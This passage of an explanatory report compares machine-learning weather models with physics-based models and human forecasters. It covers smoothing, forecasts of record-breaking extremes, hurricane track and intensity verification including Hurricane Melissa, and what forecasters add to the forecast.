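Most of these tests used early learned models. For the World Meteorological Organization's comparison, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues collected newer models from ECMWF and five national services, with 122 ten-day forecasts spread across 2024. They say recent development has reduced the excessive smoothing, poor balance and impossible results of the first generation.

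Learned models still smooth their forecasts. By day ten, all six had too little wind energy in features smaller than about 2,000 kilometres. Germany's AICON kept the most detail, largely because its developers trained it on single steps. The China Meteorological Administration's model kept the least, losing energy even in patterns about 8,000 kilometres across. It also had the smallest temperature errors of the six after day seven, so a service that chose its model by average error alone would have picked the one with the least realistic charts.

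The hybrid models in the comparison kept most of the fine detail. Their temperature errors were 0.1 to 0.2°C larger than those of the learned models that guided them, probably because a misplaced sharp feature adds more error than a misplaced smooth one.

Developers are also trying to improve balance through training. In *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025), a model trained without a constraint linking its fields produced, after day 15, pressure patterns that implied persistent, implausible easterly winds. The balance was steadier when the model was trained with the constraint.

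Correcting the smoothing can go too far. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that most models trained on squared error lose fine-scale energy, while FourCastNet 3, a probabilistic model trained with a different score, has too much of it. A forecaster used to adding detail to smooth charts would have to remove detail from FourCastNet 3's. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tested four recent probabilistic models, still concludes that learned models need better physical constraints.

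So the third premise holds for some cues, mainly fine detail and vertical motion, and more for some models than others. But forecasters whose service still runs a physics-based model can also check that model for the rising air that the learned model blurs. They would lose this option if the service stopped running the physics-based model to save money.

An inconsistency, such as wind and pressure that disagree, can also help a forecaster by warning that something has gone wrong. A physics-based model's mistakes can be harder to notice because its winds, temperatures and rainfall are usually consistent with one another even when the forecast is wrong.

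### Realistic forecasts can be less accurate

Forecasters in the 2024 testbed liked the GFS's realistic detail more than its scores justified. Work on the butterfly effect suggests that this preference could mislead them. In the butterfly effect, tiny differences in the starting state grow rapidly until they change the large-scale weather. In physics-based models, they grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no such growth in the learned models they trained on weather data.

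They then ran versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. With steps of one hour instead of 24, the growth of small differences was much closer to that in a physics-based model, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Error also builds up when a model repeats more steps, which could explain this result. But they saw the same trade-off in a simple mathematical system where they could control the training data. Networks trained on every scale of motion behaved most realistically, but their forecasts were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow, large-scale part.

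Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The network learns the average effect of these motions on large-scale weather without picking up their fast-growing errors. The same group also trained networks to run backwards and reconstruct past weather from the present, with useful results for 6.5 days. Physics-based equations fail at this because small errors explode when the equations run in reverse. These networks do not reason from cause to effect as a forecaster does.

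The lack of a butterfly effect in learned models may matter less for daily forecasting than it sounds, because they behaved like physics-based models when the differences in the starting state were larger. A forecaster who rejects a chart because it looks unrealistic may be rejecting the better forecast. Ben-Bouallègue, who works at ECMWF, concedes that physical realism is sometimes more desired than needed. How much realism is needed depends on the decision. A smooth chart may be good enough to say that next week will be unsettled, but not to estimate the strongest gust at a port.

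### Whether forecasters need to know how the model works

Forecasters learned when to distrust physics-based models without ever inspecting their code. A forecaster who knows that a model runs too warm in a certain valley does not need to know which line of code is responsible. Physics-based models are not fully transparent even to their developers. As Ben-Bouallègue notes, developers tune parts of them to data, much as they train a learned model.

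This is a good reply to the demand that somebody explain how a learned model works before forecasters use it, but a weaker one to the worry about causal reasoning, because a physics-based model uses the same quantities as the forecaster. If it forecasts heavy rain, the forecaster can trace the rain to moist air flowing in and rising, then check the moisture against a weather balloon. Its errors often have a physical cause too. By contrast, one of Martin and Lin's interviewees, a research meteorologist at the US National Weather Service, described learned models producing stationary waves in humidity and pressure that had no clear physical origin and seemed to come from the structure of the network. Forecasters can ignore these waves if they know about them, but may otherwise waste time looking for a meteorological cause.

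Forecasters therefore need to know something about how a learned model computes, but most of what they need fits on a page: what data its developers trained it on, how long its time steps are, how much it smooths its forecasts, and which false patterns it tends to produce.

Beylich and colleagues converted the internal state of three forecasting networks into a weather map after every layer. In all three, the early layers set the large-scale pattern and later ones added finer detail. Even when all of GraphCast's main layers were bypassed, the change it forecast in the 500 hPa pattern had a correlation of 0.82 with the change in the full forecast. Large-scale winds were close to balance from the start, and smaller features came closer to it layer by layer. Such work may help developers find where a fault arises, but forecasters can't yet use it to judge whether a particular storm forecast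 is wrong.

Alan Thorpe, a former head of ECMWF, and Florian Pappenberger, its deputy head at the time, set out the disagreement in their 2024 exchange, *Machine learning and physics in weather forecasting*. Thorpe argues that forecasts should satisfy the laws of physics, and asks how anyone can trust a model in a critical situation without physical reasons for its forecasts. Pappenberger replies that many users probably do not notice or care about physical consistency, and wonders whether forecasts could be accurate enough without it.

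Pappenberger is probably right about most users. A farmer wants to know whether it will rain on Saturday and has no use for the vertical motion. But the farmer relies on someone else to check the forecast, and Thorpe asks how that person can do so. Pappenberger shares the concern about explanation and hopes for methods that trace a prediction back to the data behind it.

They also disagree about how much a verification record can show. Thorpe thinks the usual error scores can mislead and wants measures of physical consistency used alongside them. The Chinese model in the WMO comparison supports his view, because its errors were low but its forecasts lacked detail. A long record broken down by weather type may still be enough for a forecaster in common weather, though not for rare events.

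### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

Developers have tried to give forecasters the missing reasons by adding explanations to a model's output. The South Korean team built three versions of a display for its rainfall model and showed them to four forecasters at the Korea Meteorological Administration. Version A gave only the prediction. Version B added the model's past performance for that type of rain, a map of the radar areas that most influenced the prediction, and a map of the model's confidence. Version C simplified the explanations and added other weather charts.

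The forecasters rated B and C as more trustworthy than A. But they found the influence maps hard to understand, and thought they were unlikely to use them or the confidence maps at work, where they often have to decide quickly. Showing past performance by rain type, the simplest of the three explanations, raised trust without these drawbacks.

Experts also got mixed results from the influence maps for individual storms. For one storm, the map highlighted an area where moist air from two seas was meeting over a mountain range, which made physical sense. For another, it highlighted the edge of the radar's range, probably because the rain was moving in from outside. This second map may have correctly shown what the network used, but the forecaster could not learn from it why the rain would grow.

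The confidence maps could be more useful than the forecasters' reaction suggests. Before the team corrected them, the model's confidence at six hours differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points. After the correction, the average difference was less than one point. A forecaster could use the corrected maps without understanding the network, provided the display made them quick to read.

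The team concludes that the explanations made the model more useful for decisions as well as more trusted. But the study collected only the forecasters' ratings and did not measure their decisions, and the ratings are themselves tentative because there were only four participants.

Higher trust can make decisions worse. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 forecasts are wrong and a forecaster catches 10 of them. With an explanation that makes every forecast look more convincing, the forecaster might catch only five, yet rate the model as more trustworthy. A proper test would give forecasters a mix of right and wrong forecasts, with and without explanations, and count how many wrong ones they corrected and how many right ones they made worse. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues plan to do part of what such a test needs by having operational meteorologists judge rainfall forecasts without knowing which kind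 of model produced them.

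## Rare and record-breaking weather

The American forecasters who worried that AI would miss extreme events had a sound reason. Training does not directly constrain what a network does in conditions it was not trained on. Suppose the hottest day in a region's training data reached 38°C. The network's forecast for a day that should reach 41°C may be good, if what it learned from cooler days still holds, or it may stay near 38°C. A physics-based model has no such boundary, because it solves the same equations at both temperatures.

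### How average scores hide failures

Extreme weather is so rare that it barely affects average forecast scores. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) counted 162,751 heat records over land in 2020, treating each grid point and time as a separate case. That is about one in 1,100 of the cases checked.

Suppose two models each forecast 1,000 days, one of them extreme. Model A is typically wrong by 2.0°C on ordinary days and by 3°C on the extreme day. Model B is typically wrong by 1.9°C on ordinary days and by 10°C on the extreme day. The root-mean-square error, the usual score, is 2.00°C for A and 1.93°C for B. A service that chose by this score would pick B, even though B is much less accurate on the extreme day, when accuracy matters most.

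According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023. Similarly, according to *TailWeather* (2026), a model with low temperature errors can still be poor at detecting heatwaves.

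*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. It covers heatwaves, freezes, severe thunderstorm days, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of very moist air) from 2020 to 2024, with separate scores for each. Heatwave forecasts are scored on the night-time minimum as well as the daytime maximum, because more people die when nights stay hot. But a test made up only of disasters has the opposite fault, since a model that forecast disaster every day would do well on it. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The benchmark therefore also includes marginal events for heat, cold and thunderstorms.

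### Rare in one place, or without precedent anywhere

Heavy snow is rare in New Orleans, but moist air meets freezing air somewhere in the world every winter. A global machine-learning model uses the same network for every location, so it may be able to apply what it learned in one region to another. A storm stronger than any in the training data is a harder test, because the model has no comparable example from any region.

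Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested both situations. Tropical cyclones are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. The team trained the learned model FourCastNet on five versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015. To remove strong cyclones, they deleted every atmospheric state with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which was a quarter of the data. They trained each version five times from random starting values, then tested all 25 models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 in Category 5, the strongest class.

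| What the team removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones | Much too weak; pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific only | Some skill on western Pacific storms |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Some skill on North Atlantic storms |

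The second version rules out a smaller training set as the explanation. The third failed even when the team started it from a storm that was already very strong. It weakened the storm, as if pulling it back towards the strengths in its training data. That data included winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these did not help because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing moisture.

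The last two versions are more encouraging. When trained without strong western Pacific storms, FourCastNet forecast three of the 13 test storms there about as well as the full version did. Training on strong storms from another ocean helped, as long as they worked in the same way as the western Pacific storms.

All the versions scored about the same on global weather, and the one trained without strong cyclones forecast the storms' tracks about as well as the full version, so the usual verification would not have revealed the fault. The experiment covered only one early model and one type of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but did not test any.

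Two real events fit the finding that precedents elsewhere can help a model forecast weather that is rare locally. AIFS forecast the US Gulf Coast snowstorm of January 2025 well, although snow on that scale is very rare there. The version then running did not forecast snowfall, so users had to work it out from the rainfall and temperature forecasts. Moldovan and colleagues record that ECMWF added snowfall in an update the following month. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions.

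The performance of learned models can vary from one extreme event to another. Presenting their study in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues noted that learned models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than ECMWF's physics-based model on the Pacific Northwest heatwave a few months later.

Past examples of extreme weather also have to be in the training data in usable form. Shruti Nath, a climate researcher, points out in a comment for the University of Oxford (2026) that learned models train mostly on analyses from regions with dense observations, such as North America, Europe and East Asia. Africa has far fewer observations, and its exposure to extreme weather is rising fast. A reanalysis covers Africa but is based on fewer measurements there.

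### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues ran the first large test of machine-learning forecasts of record-breaking weather. For every land grid point outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They checked how well GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi forecast values beyond those extremes in 2018 and 2020. These records are local and monthly, so an unusually mild January day can count as a heat record.

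The machine-learning models mostly beat the high-resolution version of ECMWF's IFS across all the weather of 2020. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, the IFS had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the biggest advantage in the first few days. The machine-learning models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in step with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

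Two studies from October 2026 dispute that interpretation. Training a model on squared error pushes its forecasts toward the average of the possible outcomes, which will be too low on days picked because they turned out extreme. Suppose that on a certain kind of day the temperature varies around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the record is 40°C. The best single forecast is 38°C. The record falls on about 16% of such days, and on those days the forecast is on average 3.1 degrees too low. On days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees, it is 4.7 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin even though 38°C is still the best single forecast. The high-resolution IFS avoids this effect because it computes one possible outcome instead of an average.

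To address part of this problem, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models only on cases where both GraphCast and the IFS forecast a record, and the IFS still did better. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that the temperature results depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. In two-day forecasts of the 2020 heat and cold records, all three learned models beat the IFS when checked against ERA5, but the IFS did better when checked against ECMWF's operational analysis. On wind records, the IFS had smaller errors against both datasets.

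Comparing ensembles with ensembles is fairer, because an ensemble can give a record some probability even if its average stays below the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the IFS ensemble on heat records in 2022. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better.

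They also counted the records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble, so that a forecaster looking at that ensemble would have seen no sign of them. The IFS ensemble missed 39–45% of records in this way, GenCast 11–21% and WeatherNext 2 9–17%. All of them missed a larger share of the records measured at weather stations, about half for the learned ensembles and a little over 60% for the IFS ensemble.

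These results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their lead, and at some times of day the IFS ensemble was better at forecasting whether records would occur. The station results, which favour the learned ensembles, matter more here because they come from thermometers.

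Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the records when they tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the IFS ensemble at the old record, on a measure that combines the probability and size of record-breaking values. At a threshold two standard deviations of local variability above the record, they scored 55–62% better. If the learned models could not go beyond their training range, their advantage should have shrunk at the higher threshold.

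But much of that gain came from days on which no record fell. The IFS ensemble forecast these very deep heat records about eight times too often, and the learned ensembles gave fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases passed the deeper threshold, and on those WeatherNext 2's forecasts scored 18% worse than the IFS ensemble's on a measure covering the full range of temperatures. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they do not help a city on the day a record falls. The wind results were mixed, and one of the four ensembles did worse than the IFS ensemble on wind records throughout.

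So learned models can forecast at least some record heat. This does not contradict the cyclone experiment, because the evidence covers a single year and a local record may have had precedents elsewhere in the training data.

### Good hurricane tracks, poor hurricane strength

AIFS forecast hurricane tracks well in 2025 but had almost no skill at forecasting intensity. A correction in August 2026 cut the intensity error by about two-thirds in tests on past storms.

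Strong hurricanes form every year and AIFS's training data contained decades of them, so this was probably not a failure on unprecedented weather, but the data showed them too weak. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. They found that other learned models also forecast track better than strength. For 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did in about 90% of cases. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both made the peak winds too weak. Their forecast strengths stayed close to ERA5's even though their developers had later trained them on ECMWF's sharper operational analyses. ECMWF also trained AIFS on ERA5 first and operational analyses second, and smoothing would weaken its storms further.

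A forecaster could probably have spotted the AIFS fault in real time. If an aircraft measures a central pressure of 940 hPa and the AIFS forecast starts at 965 hPa, the forecaster can see that the model's storm is too weak and, after three or four hurricanes, that this happens regularly. Checking the chart for physical consistency would help less, because in the storms Chalumeau and colleagues studied, wind still rose as pressure fell, much as it does in ECMWF's analyses. A storm that was too weak could therefore look like an ordinary one.

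A forecaster who notices that the predicted strength is wrong still needs other guidance to estimate the right one, especially when a storm strengthens within hours, as Hurricane Melissa did in October 2025. The size of the later correction also suggests that much of the error was systematic. Developers can remove that kind of error for every storm at once, while a forecaster has to allow for it each time.

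Forecasters would have found the fault in the withheld-cyclone experiment much harder to catch. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones predicted that Hurricane Lee of 2023 would first weaken and then slowly strengthen into a moderate Category 3 hurricane. A forecaster who saw warm water and light winds aloft might have questioned the weakening. But the Category 3 hurricane would have looked believable, and Sun and colleagues stress that the model's output contained no sign of the error. They also checked whether wind and pressure balanced near the centre of the storms. The version trained with strong cyclones failed that check about as badly, so a forecaster could not have used the check to decide which version to trust.

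### Keeping famous events out of training

In *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?* (2026), Nath and Palmer call for more rigorous testing before public forecasting agencies widely adopt machine-learning models. Under their framework, as described in Gizmodo's *AI Is Changing the Way We Predict the Weather*, developers would withhold an agreed set of "iconic" extreme events, such as the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, from training and use them only for testing.

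Developers have good reason to train on every available year. AIFS was trained on ERA5 data up to 2022, which included the Pacific Northwest heatwave and the European heatwave of July 2022. A good forecast of either would show little about how AIFS handles a heatwave that was not in its training data. McGovern and colleagues chose their cases from 2020 to 2024 because many models had not been trained on those years, but they acknowledge that newer models sometimes are.

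Withholding one event from training is not enough if similar ones remain. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a program that generates rainfall patterns. Its training data excluded all 96 storm samples with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, because a random split would have left equally extreme storms in both the training and test data. Developers of weather models would have to decide which other events to remove along with the Pacific Northwest heatwave. Removing only that week would test whether the model can use precedents from elsewhere. To test whether it can forecast such a heatwave without precedents, they would have to remove every comparable one.

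The proposal conflicts with a weather service's wish to have its operational model learn from the worst events on record. The service could train two versions, one without those events for testing and one with them for daily use. Each version of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four graphics processors, which is feasible for a weather service, though larger models need more computing. The service would then be judging the model it uses by the results of a slightly different one. That seems acceptable if the versions differ only in their data, since the next unprecedented event will be missing from both training sets. Developers could also adjust their models until they did well on a short, public list of famous events, so changing the list from time to time would help.

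### Would a forecaster do better?

Learned models may fail in unprecedented weather, but forecasters lack experience of such weather too, so having a person take over may not help. A forecaster with 30 years in one office has seen fewer extreme events than there are in a model's training data covering four decades of the whole globe, and nobody has experience of local conditions more extreme than any on record. Some forecasters may also make a forecast less extreme to bring it closer to the weather they know, the same error that Zhang and colleagues found in learned models.

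Wessel and colleagues later compared forecasts for London on 19 July 2022, when the temperature broke the local record. The physics-based IFS ensemble and the machine-learning ensembles gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. At both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every IFS member was too cool, while the machine-learning ensembles, particularly GenCast, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. A forecaster who had both kinds of guidance and trusted the physics-based ensemble because the heat was unprecedented would have made the forecast worse.

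Forecasters also can't correct a forecast just by knowing that the model tends to run low in extremes. In the earlier example, the forecast of 38°C was 3 degrees too low on the days when the record fell. If the forecaster added 3 degrees on every day of that kind, the typical error would rise from 2.0 to 3.6 degrees, because most of those days do not break the record. It is better to keep 38°C as the central forecast and tell people that there is about a one-in-six chance of a record.

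Statistical correction can also do some of the work that human forecasters might claim as their own. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard correction to the IFS ensemble, based on its errors in 2018 and 2019. The share of heat records that were hotter than every ensemble member forecast fell from 39–45% to 9–16%, about as low as for the learned ensembles. However, the correction also made the ensemble forecast records too often.

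None of these comparisons included the forecasts that meteorologists issued, so they cannot show whether people improve on the models in record-breaking weather. Wessel and colleagues say verification should ideally cover the whole forecasting chain, including forecasters' judgement.

Forecasters have some advantages even when they have never seen such an event before. They can use observations that arrive after the model run, and they can check whether the ingredients of an extreme event, such as dry soil under very warm air, are in place. They can also compare learned models with physics-based ones, which helps because the learned models that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to make errors on the same records. Zhang and colleagues want services to keep running both kinds. If one kind of model gives 38°C and the other 42°C, the forecaster may have no good way to tell which is right, but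 can still warn hospitals that 42°C is possible.

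## Does the forecaster still improve the forecast?

Hurricanes allow a comparison between models and the official forecast, which the tests on record-breaking weather lacked. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strongest wind up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares the accuracy of these forecasts with that of the guidance available to its forecasters at the time.

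Human added value is how much a forecaster improves the accuracy or usefulness of a forecast over the best available guidance. Most of the evidence is about accuracy because it is much easier to measure. A forecast can be more useful without being more accurate, for example if it changes less from one update to the next.

### Measuring what a forecaster adds

Skill compares a forecast's error with that of a baseline:

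skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. In 2025 the Center's official three-day forecasts for Atlantic storms missed the storm's position by an average of 81.4 nautical miles (about 151 kilometres). The forecast errors in the table come from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Center's review of that season.

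| Baseline | Average error (nautical miles) | Skill of the official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5, which uses only the storm's recent behaviour and that of past storms | 293.5 | 72% |
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 102.7 | 21% |
| HCCA, an automatic weighted blend of models | 87.4 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind's learned hurricane model | 66.5 | −22% |

The Center normally reports skill against CLIPER5. This helps separate good forecasting from easy storms, because CLIPER5 also does well in years when storms move predictably. But the 72% includes the contributions of satellites, supercomputers and models. Measuring the forecaster's own contribution requires comparing the forecast with the guidance the forecaster had. For this reason, some critics have urged the Center to use a blend of models as its baseline.

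Comparing forecasters with the best single model is a harsh version of the test. If ten equally good models run for a season, one will come out ahead by luck, and no forecaster could have known in advance which to follow. DeepMind's model was new in 2025, so forecasters had little reason to trust it over aids with a long record. A second good season would make it much less likely that the model's success was luck.

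The comparison is fair in its timing. The midday run of the main US physics-based model, for instance, finishes about an hour after the Center issues its midday forecast, so the Center takes the previous run, shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength, and scores that version. It does the same with DeepMind's model.

### A forecaster against a simple rule

People doubted whether human forecasters improve the forecast long before machine-learning weather models existed. Purcell and Carlsen, of the Meteorological Service of Canada, report that their storm prediction centre automated its forecasts for days three to five in 2001, mainly because of workload. Many of its meteorologists complained that they could do better. The centre offered to score any changes they wanted to make, but nobody accepted the offer for more than three years.

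Carlsen, who had the centre's best verification scores in 2004, took up the offer that autumn. From 30 September to 15 December he revised the automatic forecasts for five Prairie cities. He compared each with an average of forecasts from other models and agencies, and looked more closely where they differed. The centre also tested a crude automatic rule that involved no meteorology. The rule made sunny forecasts cloudier and raised the daytime high whenever it was less than nine degrees above the night-time low.

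| | Carlsen | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 495 | 748 |
| Share of changes that helped | 72% | 76% |
| Effect on cloud errors | −57% | −54% |
| Effect on temperature errors | −6% | −18% |
| Effect on precipitation errors | +7% | +1% |
| Effect on overall error | −4% | −9% |

Carlsen improved the forecast, but less than the rule did. Most of his gains came from correcting the automatic forecast's regular faults, which a program can also do. Forecasting rain and snow required more meteorological judgement, and only 27 of his 75 changes to those forecasts helped. In a national survey, precipitation was also the part of the forecast the public cared about most.

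One forecaster in one autumn is a small sample. Autumn is also when the automatic forecasts were at their worst on the Prairies, so both Carlsen and the rule had more to correct than in summer. However, an older and larger comparison also found that forecasters added little at this range. Over the five years to January 2001, they reduced the average error in day-three forecasts of high temperatures by only 0.15 degrees, to 4.01, and made the forecasts of overnight lows worse.

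Neither result applies to the first two days of the forecast. Purcell and Carlsen report that official short-range forecasts improved considerably after the centre began verifying them in detail and its forecasters revived short-term techniques. The experiment does show that beating raw model output is too easy a test, so a forecaster should be compared with output that a program has already corrected for the model's usual errors.

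### Hurricane tracks in 2025 and 2026

The Center's forecasters face stronger competition than Carlsen did. The table compares the average track errors, in nautical miles, of the official forecast and DeepMind's model on the same cases in 2025.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
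| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. "Slightly" is fair at 12 hours, but at 72 hours the model's error was 18% smaller. The official forecasts were that accurate only about 63 hours ahead, so the model gave roughly nine hours' more notice. In the eastern Pacific, its advantage grew to 27% at 96 hours.

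DeepMind's model was more accurate than even strong official forecasts. Those for the eastern Pacific set accuracy records at every range from 24 to 120 hours, and in both regions the official tracks beat nearly all the other models.

A single season has fewer independent cases than forecasts, because successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share the same error. The Atlantic comparison has 103 forecasts at 72 hours and only 59 at 120 hours, so the official forecast's 3% advantage at 120 hours is weak evidence of a real difference. The model also became available too late for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

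But the model did well again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives scores compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. Up to 6 September, the model's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones at five days. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on intensity, the speed of a storm's strongest sustained wind. In mid-October, Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The Center has not yet published its verification of the full 2026 season. It completed the 2025 report at the end of March 2026.

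The 2026 scores depend mostly on Pacific storms. The Atlantic had ten named storms and only one hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026). The Atlantic hurricane formed on 7 October (WeatherNation, *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up*, 2026), so the 30% figure does not include it.

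A longer test gave a more modest result. 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a University at Albany test of Google's model on 385 tropical cyclones worldwide between June 2022 and May 2026. Beyond one day ahead, the model was about as accurate as human forecasters. Its performance varied by ocean, it tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, and it gave too narrow a range of outcomes.

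The Albany study is also useful because many of the people who score the official forecasts have worked on the model. Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez co-authored the August 2026 *Nature* paper on it, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Their involvement is unlikely to bias the track scores, since a track error is the distance between two points on a map, but it could have more influence on how they explain the scores or which storms they single out.

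### The Center's account of its own forecasts

In the National Weather Service's Q&A, Wallace Hogsett, then the Center's science officer, encouraged everyone to focus on the official forecast. He called it "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast", citing verification over multiple storms.

The Center's own verification report contradicts Hogsett on track forecasts for 2025. DeepMind's model had smaller errors than the official forecast at every range from 12 to 96 hours in the Atlantic and from 36 to 120 hours in the eastern Pacific. The report refers readers to the Q&A, which appeared first, so Hogsett may not have had the final figures.

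His statement fits the Atlantic track forecasts for 2023 to 2025. Over the three seasons combined, the official forecasts were about as skilful as the best blends of models and, at most lead times, about 5 percentage points more skilful than the best individual model, ECMWF's physics-based one. But the Center left out DeepMind's model, which it had for only one season. The Center could more safely have said that no single model had yet beaten its forecasts on track, intensity and steadiness together.

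The public can still reasonably follow the official forecast, which comes with wind and storm surge warnings that a model's track does not include. But forecasters need exact figures on how its accuracy compares with each model's, because if they believe the official forecast always beats any single model, they will give the best model too little weight.

### Storm strength and Hurricane Melissa

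Forecasters have done better against the model on intensity. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecasts were within one knot (1.85 kilometres per hour) of DeepMind's model from 24 to 96 hours ahead, and were better at 12 and 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific they were better at every range, by up to 2.7 knots. DeepMind's model is strong on intensity, but Local 10 reported that AIFS had negative skill on it that year.

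The most dangerous errors come with rapid intensification, when a storm's strongest winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. A coastal town may go to bed expecting a weak hurricane and wake up to a major one. The Center scores these forecasts with the critical success index:

index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

If forecasters correctly predict six rapid intensifications, miss four and predict three that don't happen, the index is 6/(6 + 4 + 3), or 0.46. For storms that intensified rapidly from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had a higher index than the guidance in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, and correctly predicted a larger share of the rapid intensifications. In the Atlantic, they also had smaller intensity errors at nearly every lead time when rapid intensification was under way or forecast. In the eastern Pacific, some blends and regional hurricane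 models did better than the official forecasts beyond 36 hours.

This is the best evidence in the Center's report that forecasters add value, but it mainly shows that they beat the older guidance, because DeepMind's model ran in only one of those seasons. The Albany team found that the model predicted rapid intensification at least as reliably as existing tools and with fewer false alarms. That study, as reported, doesn't include a comparison with forecasters on these events.

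Forecasters and Google DeepMind's model worked together on Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. The winds steering the storm were weak, and the models' predicted tracks differed widely. According to DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026), older models' forecasts shifted between a weak storm hitting Haiti and a stronger one heading for Jamaica. Five days ahead, DeepMind's model gave an 80% chance that Melissa would hit Jamaica at Category 5 strength.

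*2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a presentation by Reinhart, one of the Center's hurricane specialists, describes how forecasters handled Hurricane Melissa. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, they predicted it would reach western Jamaica as a Category 4 hurricane with 125-knot winds. The landfall position they forecast four days ahead was off by only 11 nautical miles. They gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, and Melissa came ashore with 160-knot winds.

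DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the official ones or slightly better, but the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance up to 96 hours ahead. The forecasters had seen the model's output, so these scores compare the model alone with forecasters who were using it along with everything else. That is the right comparison for measuring what forecasters add, and they added some value to the intensity forecasts for this storm.

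Five days ahead, however, the model's ensemble pointed to Category 5, while the forecasters predicted Category 4. They may have been right to hold back, since nobody had successfully forecast that much strengthening from so weak a storm before, but the ensemble was closer to what happened. Official five-day Atlantic forecasts were on average almost 9 knots too weak in 2025.

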